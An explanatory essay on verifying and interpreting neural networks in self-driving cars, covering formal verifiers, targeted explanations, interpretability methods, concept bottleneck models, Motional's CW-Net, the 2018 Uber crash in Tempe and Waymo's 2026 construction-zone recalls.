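A standard sufficient explanation treats all wrong answers alike. For a car, mistaking a Stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a No Passing sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce ViTaX, a method that lets an engineer choose which wrong answer to examine. In the example, No Passing is the closest alternative to Stop, so an ordinary verifier would focus on a relatively harmless mistake.

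ViTaX ranks the values in the image by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score for 60. It then looks for the longest list, starting from the top of this ranking, that can vary without the 60 score reaching the Stop score. Any shorter list is also safe, so ViTaX can find the longest one by binary search. A colour image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 values, so the search takes about 12 calls to the verifier.

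For the traffic signs, each value may change by 25/255, or about a tenth of the brightness range. If A is the list that ViTaX returns, the guarantee is

lowest possible score for Stop > highest possible score for 60

when the values in A vary within this limit and all other values in that photograph stay the same. Wang and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that the classification persists. But the condition compares only two classes, so the score for No Passing could still overtake both. Their method has an optional check on the order of the other classes, which they left out of the evaluation, and they acknowledge that the guarantee may not extend to every alternative.

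A ViTaX picture must also be read differently from a sufficient explanation. ViTaX varies the highlighted pixels and holds the rest fixed, whereas a sufficient explanation holds its pixels fixed and varies the rest. In the first three-pixel example, if ViTaX ranked x1 first, it would highlight x1, which the sufficient explanation {x2, x3} omits. It could not add a second pixel, because the proof would then fail.

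Wang and colleagues' own experiment confirms that the highlighted pixels are often insufficient. They kept those pixels and replaced the others with pixels from images of the alternative sign. On traffic signs, the network switched to the alternative in 30 percent of trials, compared with 7 percent for VeriX's explanations.

Researchers count short lists as an advantage because they are easier to read. ViTaX highlighted 31 values per traffic sign on average, while VeriX's explanations contained 765. The comparison is less favourable to ViTaX than it looks, because a short ViTaX list means the network tolerates changes to only a few of the values it is most sensitive to. A list can also be short because the verifier is weak. On a small digit-recognition network, an exact verifier could prove the property with 130 values varying, but a faster approximate one could prove it with only 111.

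ViTaX improves on VeriX most clearly in speed, averaging 47 seconds per traffic sign against 1,536, and 12 seconds per digit against 700. But the traffic-sign network was tiny, with one convolutional layer of eight filters, a pooling layer and an output layer. It was 85.35 percent accurate, far below ordinary networks on the same signs. For digit networks with up to 693,802 weights, Wang and colleagues used another verifier, CP-Star, which finished in under 70 seconds. CP-Star comes from research on probabilistic robustness analysis, so those results are better read as statistical guarantees than as proofs.

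### What verifiers can now prove

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which teams run their verifiers on the same networks and properties, with similar hardware and fixed time limits. Seven tools completed the 2025 edition, and α,β-CROWN won. It uses branch and bound on a graphics processor. These are its results on the tasks closest to driving and on two general image classifiers.

| Task | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
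|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classification | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Object detection (simplified YOLO) | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing from generated images | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor objects under camera movement | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Image classification, VGG16 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Image classification, vision transformers | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The traffic-sign networks have roughly 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, nearly all restricted to −1 or 1 to save memory and energy. Their designers chose three photographs for each of three networks and limited the change in brightness to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This gave 45 questions, nine of them at the smallest limit. Only two of the 45 were unresolved, so at least seven of those nine had a counterexample. Two of the three networks were more than 95 percent accurate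 on German signs, so high accuracy evidently did not make them robust.

The detection task is closer to what a perception module does. The network takes an image of 52 by 52 pixels and outputs possible boxes around objects. A proof must show that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence, however the pixels vary within the limit. But this property doesn't rule out extra boxes around objects that aren't there, and the network is a much smaller version of YOLOv2, a standard detector.

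VGG16 has 17 proofs despite being the largest of these networks. The difficulty of a proof depends more on how many ReLU units can switch than on the number of parameters, and some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, yet 75 of their 200 properties remained unresolved with changes of only 1/255. None of these figures estimates how often a typical image is safe, because the designers of several tasks removed images that were too easy to prove or to attack.

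A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. In one VNN-COMP task, all 50 properties are false, but the counterexamples are hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that changed the answer on one machine but not on another, because of rounding. A car's computer may also round differently from the one that ran the verifier. The VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

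In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) announced the next competition for July 2026 in Lisbon, so the best tools may already handle larger networks than these. Faster verifiers would not solve the more basic problem of deciding what they should prove.

### Nobody has a formula for a pedestrian

A verifier needs a precise statement of which inputs to consider and which outputs are acceptable. Sometimes an engineer can write one directly. In ACAS Xu, a long-standing VNN-COMP task, small networks advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs are physical quantities that describe the aircraft's situation, so an engineer can specify a type of encounter by giving a range for each. Three tools resolved all 186 ACAS Xu verification questions in 2025.

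For a driverless car, the natural requirement would be "for every image that contains a pedestrian, the network reports a pedestrian". To check it, the verifier would need a formula that determines which grids of brightness values contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula. It would itself be a pedestrian detector, and engineers could use it to replace the network or at least to check its answers.

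Researchers get around this by starting with a photograph that a person has labelled. They assume that the label stays correct if every pixel changes only slightly, and use the verifier to try to prove that the network's answer also stays correct. The assumption is reasonable for small changes, but the resulting set of images includes noise patterns that no camera would produce and leaves out some of the most ordinary changes on a road.

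Moving an edge by one pixel is enough to take an image outside the set the proof covers. If a row of pixels changes from 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 to 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, one value has changed by its full range, which is ten times the limit in ViTaX's traffic-sign experiments. A proof for the original photograph therefore doesn't apply if the camera turns even very slightly, if it rains, or if a lorry hides half the sign.

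Raising the limit, ε, helps only up to a point. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of medium grey. If ε is 0.5, the set around a Stop sign and the set around a 60 sign both contain the same plain grey image. A network can't classify that image as both Stop and 60, so no network could satisfy the requirement for both signs.

A more natural approach is to describe changes in the scene. In the indoor task from VNN-COMP, the designers used a detailed three-dimensional map of a room to calculate how each pixel could vary as the camera moved or turned. Their example movements are tiny, at 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The resulting set of images allows each pixel to vary separately between its lowest and highest values, so it includes images that no camera position would produce.

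### Proofs about generated scenes

Another way to address the specification problem is to generate the images with a second network. In one VNN-COMP task, this generator produces the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. It has five inputs, one for the distance to that vehicle and four for other variation in the scene. Another network estimates the distance from the generated image. The verifier treats the two networks as one and tries to prove that, for every distance in a small range, the estimate falls within a slightly wider range.

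This specification refers to metres rather than pixels, so it is much closer to what a planner needs. The verifier also only has to search five dimensions, even though the images have 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. α,β-CROWN resolved all 21 questions, with 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

The proof assumes that the generator can draw every scene that matters, and that a drawing for 20 metres shows a vehicle 20 metres away. If the generator never draws fog, the proof doesn't cover fog. If it draws the vehicle at the wrong distance, a counterexample may result from an error in the generator rather than in the estimator. Checking either assumption means comparing drawings with photographs, which brings back the difficulty of defining a scene in terms of pixels.

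It is also possible to avoid specifying the right answer for each image, and instead to specify what the whole vehicle must do. The best-known example is TaxiNet, a network that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway using a camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, described the aircraft by its distance from the centre line and its heading, and trained a generator to draw the camera's view from any such position. Two more inputs, z, accounted for other variation in the images. Each step of the movement then has the form

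steering = controller(generator(position, z))

next position = motion(position, steering)

The verifier starts with a range of positions, calculates every steering command the controller could give and every position that could follow, and then repeats. The proof is closed-loop because it includes the effect of each decision on the next image. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between VNN-COMP, which focuses only on the network's outputs, and a competition for verifying systems that contain networks.

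Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft would stay on the paved surface and move towards the centre. A closed-loop proof, unlike a proof about single images, can allow for an inaccurate steering command if later commands correct it. The VNN-COMP taxiing task supports this kind of analysis. Its designers approximated the network with simple linear formulas, and the verifier checked that the network's output never differed from theirs by more than a stated margin. Engineers can then use the formulas to analyse how the aircraft moves.

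These proofs depend on the generator in the same way, and they also assume that the equations of motion are accurate. Katz and colleagues said explicitly that their guarantee applied only to images their generator could produce, and they measured how well those images covered a set of realistic ones. That measurement is statistical, so the overall argument is no longer purely a proof.

A taxiway is also much simpler than a road junction. Two numbers describe the aircraft's position, and the markings are always in view. At a junction, the description would have to include every car, cyclist and pedestrian, as well as the weather and anything that blocks the camera's view. Each addition gives the generator more to learn and the verifier more dimensions to search.

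The generator also learns from photographs, so it can share gaps in what the network has learned. If every Stop sign in its training images stood at a junction, it might never draw one on a straight road. A verifier could then correctly prove that a car stops at every generated Stop sign, even if the car's network detects only junctions.

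## Can the network's internal signals be translated into human concepts?

A proof that a network answers Stop for every image close to a given photograph doesn't show whether the network is responding to the octagon or to the junction. An engineer could find out by looking for a signal in the network that rises when an octagon is in view and checking whether the Stop logit depends on it. Researchers have searched for such signals in trained networks, and have also built networks that must base their decisions on a short list of named concepts. The robotaxi company Motional has put one in a real car.

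### Naming units and directions

The simplest way to name a unit is to compare its responses with labels that people have drawn. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues used photographs with outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. They marked the places where a filter responded most strongly and measured how well these matched each label:

overlap score = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

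If a filter marks 500 pixels, wheels cover 400 and the two areas share 300, the score is the shared area divided by the combined area, 300/600, or 0.5. Bau and colleagues called a filter a detector if its score was above 0.04. Two areas of equal size reach that score when they share only about 8 percent of their pixels, so a filter can be called a "wheel detector" even if most of the pixels it marks are not part of a wheel. The score also doesn't measure whether later layers use the filter.

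A network may also represent a concept by a combination of many units, which no single filter would match. TCAV, a method that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore looks for a direction. To test for octagons, an engineer runs pictures of octagons and random pictures through the network, and finds the flat surface that best separates the two groups of activations (the units' values) in one layer. The concept direction v is perpendicular to that surface. The engineer can then calculate how sensitive the gap between two logits is to the concept:

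sensitivity = gradient of (z(Stop) − z(60)) · v

In the earlier example with two features, the gap was twice the second feature, so its gradient is (0, 2). If the octagon direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the junction direction is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivities are 1.6 and 1.2, and both concepts appear to favour Stop. When most of the example pictures of octagons also show junctions, the two directions will be almost the same, and the engineer needs pictures of octagons on straight roads to separate them. Users have to collect the examples by hand (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*), so TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody has thought of.

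### The car detector in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues traced several circuits by hand, following the weights that connect the units of Google's image classifier InceptionV1. One unit in a middle layer responds to cars, and its strongest inputs come from units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window unit are positive in the upper part of the filter and negative in the lower part, while those from the wheel unit are the reverse, so the car unit responds most to windows above wheels.

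This is close to the kind of reason an engineer wants, and it predicts that an upside-down car should produce a weaker response.

But the next layer is much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

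### Why one unit responds to several things

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have units. Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features as directions spaced evenly around a circle, with (1, 0) for an octagon, (−0.5, 0.87) for a cyclist and (−0.5, −0.87) for a tunnel entrance. A later layer can measure each feature by multiplying each unit's value by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adding the products and applying ReLU.

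| In view | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Octagon reading | Cyclist reading | Tunnel reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tunnel | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Octagon and cyclist | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two units can represent three features as long as only one appears at a time, but neither unit then corresponds to a single feature. The second unit rises for cyclists and falls for tunnels, so calling it a cyclist detector would be only half right. When all three features appear together, their signals cancel out and the later layer receives nothing. A test set with few such scenes would be unlikely to reveal this failure.

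A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small extra network that takes a layer's activations a, turns them into a longer list h, and rebuilds the activations from that list. De Santis and colleagues write it as

h = ReLU(W_E (a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_D h + b_D

where W_E and W_D are matrices and b_E and b_D are constants. Training minimizes the rebuilding error ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on the total size of h. The penalty keeps most entries of h at zero, in the hope that each remaining entry stands for one concept.

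In the two-unit example, an autoencoder with three entries could learn the three directions, and h would then be the last three columns of the table. This autoencoder rebuilds the activations for a lone octagon perfectly, but returns only half of the original activations for an octagon with a cyclist. Whatever an autoencoder fails to rebuild is a part of the network's computation missing from its list of concepts.

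Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1's early layers in 2024 and found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit had seemed to cover. The method also split some polysemantic units into simpler features. The features still need names. De Santis and colleagues have a language model propose names from example images and treat each one as a hypothesis, because researchers often have no good way to confirm it.

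### Circuits that come with a proof

Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing everything outside it at a constant value, often zero, and checking on sample images whether the output stays the same. A slightly different image may break the match. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use a verifier, which can check every image within a small distance of the samples. They feed the same image to the full network and to a copy reduced to the circuit, and the verifier tries to prove that

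‖circuit's logits − network's logits‖ ≤ δ

for a chosen tolerance δ. Their program tests components one at a time, as the deletion algorithm does with pixels. Each circuit covers three images, all of the same class in the classification tasks. The table compares these circuits with ones that the same search found by testing samples only.

| Network | Components | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold throughout | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
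|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6 percent | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5 percent | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2 percent | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5 percent | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most sampled circuits failed somewhere within the limits, which is a good reason to distrust circuits that nobody has checked this way. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. But the networks are tiny, and the largest in the table has 72 filters, compared with 4,224 in VGG16. The proved traffic-sign circuits also keep about 62 percent of the filters, so they do little to simplify the network.

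Setting the other components to zero is questionable, since they may never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's when the other components take any values they could have over a range of images. With this requirement, the average circuit for the small photographs had 65.6 of the 72 filters.

A network may have more than one faithful circuit with no unnecessary parts. In a toy example from the same paper, a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the second. One of its six parts copies the second input. Another copies the first input, and a third indicates whether the two inputs differ, so together these two parts also determine the second input. Both the single part and the pair are therefore faithful circuits. An investigator who saw only the pair would describe a roundabout calculation involving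 an input that doesn't affect the answer.

The proofs identify which filters are enough to reproduce the logits near three photographs, but an engineer must still work out what concept each filter detects.

### Removing objects from the scene

Researchers can start with an object, rather than a unit, and see what changes when the object is removed. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this with NVIDIA's transformer-based Alpamayo 1 in *What Do They See?*. They took 210 front-camera images from nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. For each object, they used an image generator to paint over it with plausible background, a technique called inpainting, which gave 3,062 pairs of images.

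Alpamayo 1 produces several possible paths for each image. Panda and colleagues averaged the paths and measured how far the average moved when an object disappeared:

AD = average over all time steps of the distance between the two average paths

| Object removed | Number | Average AD (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 |
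| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 |

Traffic lights rank high despite their small size in the image. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. The colour could be determined for only 119 of the 531 lights. One would hope that a driving system responds more to red lights than to green ones, as this one did on average.

The results for single objects are much less orderly. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one stepping into the car's path. When the team repeated the experiment with three random seeds, only 5.7 percent of objects kept the same rank. According to the paper's table, 39.7 percent of the objects in the top three stayed there. The paper's text gives 14.6 percent, but the table lists that figure as the share that kept their exact rank.

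Part of this instability is probably noise. The paths are random samples, and for a quarter of the cars, removal moved the average path by about 5 centimetres or less. Panda and colleagues also gave the model a single still image and blanked out its other cameras, so it was not operating normally. They suggest that redundancy also contributes. When a person on a crossing and two red lights all indicate that the car should stop, removing any one of them may change little. A crash investigator who removed only the pedestrian could wrongly conclude that the pedestrian had not mattered.

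Inpainting can leave traces of the removed object, so *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes scenes in which the red glare of a removed car's tail lights remains. What fills the gap also depends on the inpainting program. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) tests whether this matters by recreating 1,306 altered scenes with a very different program, and its main result held. In Panda and colleagues' study, removing a larger object also means repainting more of the image, which could account for some of the effect of buses. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road would help to separate the effect of removing a bus from the effect of repainting.

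They then compared each layer's activations before and after each removal, measuring the difference as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The difference stayed flat in the first 15 or so of the language model's 36 layers. It then rose to about 0.06 for buses and about 0.02 for trucks by the last layer, but stayed near zero for cars.

For the image encoder, the paper reports differences of about −0.0000001 and concludes that the repainted area is more self-consistent than the original. But one minus a cosine cannot be negative, so these values look more like rounding error than a property of the images.

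The language model passes a summary of the scene to a separate component that draws the path. Panda and colleagues classed the change each removal made to this summary, and to the path's accuracy, as large if it was above the median and small if it was below. Both changes were large in 33.0 percent of cases and both were small in 33.1 percent. Only the change in the summary was large in 16.9 percent, and only the change in accuracy was large in another 16.9 percent. Each group would hold 25 percent if the two were unrelated, so the summary is linked to the path, but fairly weakly. The cases where only the change in accuracy was large suggest that some objects affect the path other than through the summary.

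They also tried to read object names directly from the activations with a tool made for language models, but this failed. The word "bus" even became more likely once the bus was gone. They infer that the model doesn't represent objects as words at any layer, although the tool may be unsuited to this kind of model. They acknowledge that their measurements show what changes between two runs, but not why it changes or which internal computations are responsible.

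### Forcing the decision through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids the search by fixing the concepts in advance. One part of the network predicts from the image whether each named concept is present, and a second part uses only those predictions to choose the answer. For a sign network, the second part might be

z(Stop) − z(60) = 2 · octagon + red − 3 · digits

With scores of 0.9 for octagon, 0.8 for red and 0.1 for digits, the gap is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.3, and an engineer can see what each concept contributes. Setting the octagon score to 0 reduces the gap to 0.5, so the engineer can test a counterfactual without repainting anything.

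All of this relies on the octagon unit carrying information about octagons and nothing else, which training doesn't ensure. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example. The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, the only concepts are "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and the images contain no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are always absent, so they should be useless. Yet the network does much better than chance, as *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) notes.

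The network can do this because its concept scores are graded. Suppose a 9 looks slightly like a 4 and scores 0.2 for the concept "4", while a 0 scores 0.01. The second part can learn to treat 0.2 as a sign of an odd number. Researchers call this information leakage. Rounding the scores to yes or no would remove it in this example, since both digits would get a no, but rounding also discards real uncertainty about whether a concept is present. On a road, an octagon unit could score 0.9 for an octagon at a junction and 0.7 for one on a straight road, and the second part could use the difference.

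Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing everything about its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. In the worst case, one unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. They add a penalty that makes each unit's value predictable from the concept label alone. For a concept that is either present or absent, this pushes the unit towards 3 on every image with the concept and −3 on every other image. The second part of the network then receives about the same value for every octagon, wherever it stands.

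### Concepts taken from the network itself

People who choose concepts in advance may pick ones that don't help with the task or that a camera cannot detect. For example, De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" in lists of concepts that language models wrote for pictures of skin lesions. Their method, M-CBM, extracts the concepts from a trained network instead.

A sparse autoencoder splits the network's last features into candidate concepts. GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate a candidate and ten that don't, and proposes a name. It then marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. The researchers train a new bottleneck layer on those marks instead of using the autoencoder's own units, because the names might not fit those units. For ImageNet, this produced 2,648 concepts, which cost about 16 cents each.

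To keep explanations short and limit leakage, they adjust the last layer until, on average, five concepts account for at least 95 percent of the contributions to a class's score. The table gives the accuracy under that limit, in percent.

| Images | Original network | M-CBM | Best earlier bottleneck method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.67 | 73.70 | 69.12 |
| Skin lesions | 79.37 | 72.75 | 64.55 |
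| ImageNet | 76.15 | 72.18 | 62.20 |

M-CBM scores 3 to 7 percentage points lower than the original network. None of the tasks tested involves driving, where an engineer would have to weigh a similar loss against the value of the explanation.

To test for leakage, they replace the concepts with random words, annotate the images for those words, and train again. An earlier method, VLG-CBM, came close to the original network's accuracy on birds with random words and only one or two concepts per decision. It had looked for each concept only in images of the class to which it had assigned that concept, so a word marked as present on only one species served as a label for that species.

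With three to five concepts per decision, M-CBM did better with real concepts than with random words. With ten or more, the random words did about as well. De Santis and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. They also say that nobody has a systematic way to check whether a network learned a concept as intended or relies on something that tends to appear with it. People can read the last layer, but they still can't see how the network decides whether an octagon is present.

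### CW-Net in a real car

Motional and MIT have tested a bottleneck in a car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of a paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2026, describes their system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). CW-Net explains the planner rather than the perception module. The planner works from a symbolic description of the scene.

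MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes CW-Net, a concept classifier that researchers inserted into the middle of an existing planner. It converts the planner's internal summary of the scene into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The final part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose the path, and a display shows them to the person in the driver's seat. The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and trained the system to imitate the original planner's decisions. In the preprint, the driving metrics changed by less than 1 percent.

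*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes the best-known test, in which a car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the team removed it. The display had been showing a stopped vehicle ahead, though none was there.

In another test, the car consistently stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The display suggested otherwise, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency system had braked. This case is the most useful because the car's behaviour looked correct, so an ordinary road test would have counted it as a success.

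The preprint also describes a case with a parked car, in which the team ran a parallel version of CW-Net that computes the concepts alongside the planner's decision. The displayed concepts did not control the car, so this case is not evidence that they caused its behaviour, even if the safety driver learned something from them.

Accounts differ on where the car drove. The preprint mentions only a closed course and a private lot, and MIT News mentions a private track, but Tomov writes that the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. The accounts may be compatible, since MIT News also reports that the online study used situations recorded on roads in Las Vegas.

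In the preprint, that study had 120 non-expert participants, who predicted what the car would do with or without CW-Net's explanations. The explanations significantly improved their predictions. This is good evidence that people can use the concepts, but it doesn't show that the concepts are faithful. If "approaching stopped vehicle" activated whenever the car was about to brake, it would help people predict braking whatever the cause.

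### Do CW-Net's concepts cause its decisions?

Kenny and colleagues argue that the explanations are causally faithful because the decision passes through the concept units. The argument is sound, though limited, for the version that works this way. It holds even for the traffic cone, where the statement "there is a stopped vehicle ahead" was false but the unit with that label was active and affected the decision.

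The label is the weaker part of the claim. In the preprint, the concepts have a precision of 23 percent and a recall of 77 percent. Suppose a concept applies in 100 of 10,000 scenes. CW-Net would detect it in 77 of them, but would also detect it in about 258 of the 9,900 scenes where it doesn't apply. That is a false alarm rate of only 2.6 percent, but when a safety driver sees the concept appear, it would be correct less than a quarter of the time.

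These errors are hard to reconcile with driving that is almost as good as the original planner's, because a car that braked at every falsely reported vehicle would drive much worse. Some of the labels used for scoring may be wrong, or the final part of the planner may give little weight to the least reliable concepts. That part may also respond to small differences in the scores, as the odd-or-even network did, in which case the units carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. It would help to apply the random-word test by training CW-Net on shuffled concept labels. If it drove just as well, the names would explain very little.

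Kenny and colleagues accept that CW-Net cannot explain why it assigns a particular concept. In the cone test, the team learned that a "stopped vehicle" signal was stopping the car, but not what had triggered the signal. Tomov attributes the signal to the planner's training data, but an engineer would still have to find the scenes responsible. If the perception module mistook a Stop sign for a 60 km/h sign, CW-Net could at most show how the planner used the wrong label, because CW-Net does not receive the pixels that led to the mistake.

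## What do safety standards and crash investigators ask for, and which methods supply it?

Investigators faced a limit like CW-Net's after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. They could see the labels the software had given her but could not tell what had produced them. They still explained most of the crash, using the car's logs and Uber's descriptions of its software.

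### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's driving software struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car approached at about 45 mph and was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such crashes, reconstructed what the software had recorded about her.

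| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
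| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The first label came from radar and the later ones from lidar. To predict where an object was going, the software combined the object's past positions with a typical goal for that kind of object. But according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it was designed to stop using the past positions whenever the label changed. The changing labels would have done less harm without this rule.

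Suppose a person is 6 metres to the left of the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. Half a second later the distance is 5.25 metres. From these two positions, the software can calculate that the person will enter the lane in another three and a half seconds. If it discards the first position, it can't calculate a speed from the one that remains. When this happened, Uber's software had to rely on the goal it assigned to the object. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane, and it gave unknown objects no goal, so it treated them as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

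Other rules explain why the car didn't brake. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, leaving the human operator to act. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down until about a second before impact.

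The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began, as roughly calculated from the logged speeds. Uber also limited how abruptly braking could build up, so braking at once would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. Uber later raised that limit to four times its original value, which, with the same maximum braking, would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph. A correct prediction a few seconds earlier would have made far more difference.

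### What the logs could not explain

The investigators also obtained answers to counterfactual questions. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off, would have responded. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so a real car might have done worse.

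Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through newer software, which kept an object's past positions when its label changed. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained several changes, so the replay doesn't show which of them was necessary. Each company also had an interest in the result of its own simulation.

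Neither simulation explains why a woman with a bicycle produced the labels "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" in turn. The NTSB attributed this to Uber's design, which did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. That accounts for the missing label "pedestrian", but not for the switching between the others. An investigator would have needed access to the classifier to explain the switching. They could then, for instance, have removed the bicycle from the lidar data and checked whether the label became stable. A heatmap of the camera image would have helped little, because the labels came from other sensors and the woman became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact.

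Explaining the labels would probably have changed few of the NTSB's conclusions. The agency's six recommendations concern safety self-assessments, state approval of road tests and Uber's management of risk. It also found that the danger from an automated driving system's limitations depends on the safeguards around it, and Uber had removed two of them, the second human operator and Volvo's automatic braking. But an engineer who wanted to correct the classifier would have needed to know more about the labels, because keeping an object's past positions reduces the harm from a wrong label but doesn't make one less likely.

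### Waymo's construction zones

In 2026, Waymo found a fault, issued an update and then saw similar incidents again. Its recall filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

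The filing attributes the behaviour to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. The remedy depends on which occurred, because the first is a planning failure and the second a perception failure. Waymo's update addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority and slowing the car when it might be in one. By 29 June, all 3,871 affected vehicles that could drive without a human had the update.

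*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo says none involved a collision or an injury. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the two cases that led the state to act. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and the next day another car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides elsewhere and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy that would let them return to freeways.

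The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The department saw a pattern, and said in a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the incidents had happened after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

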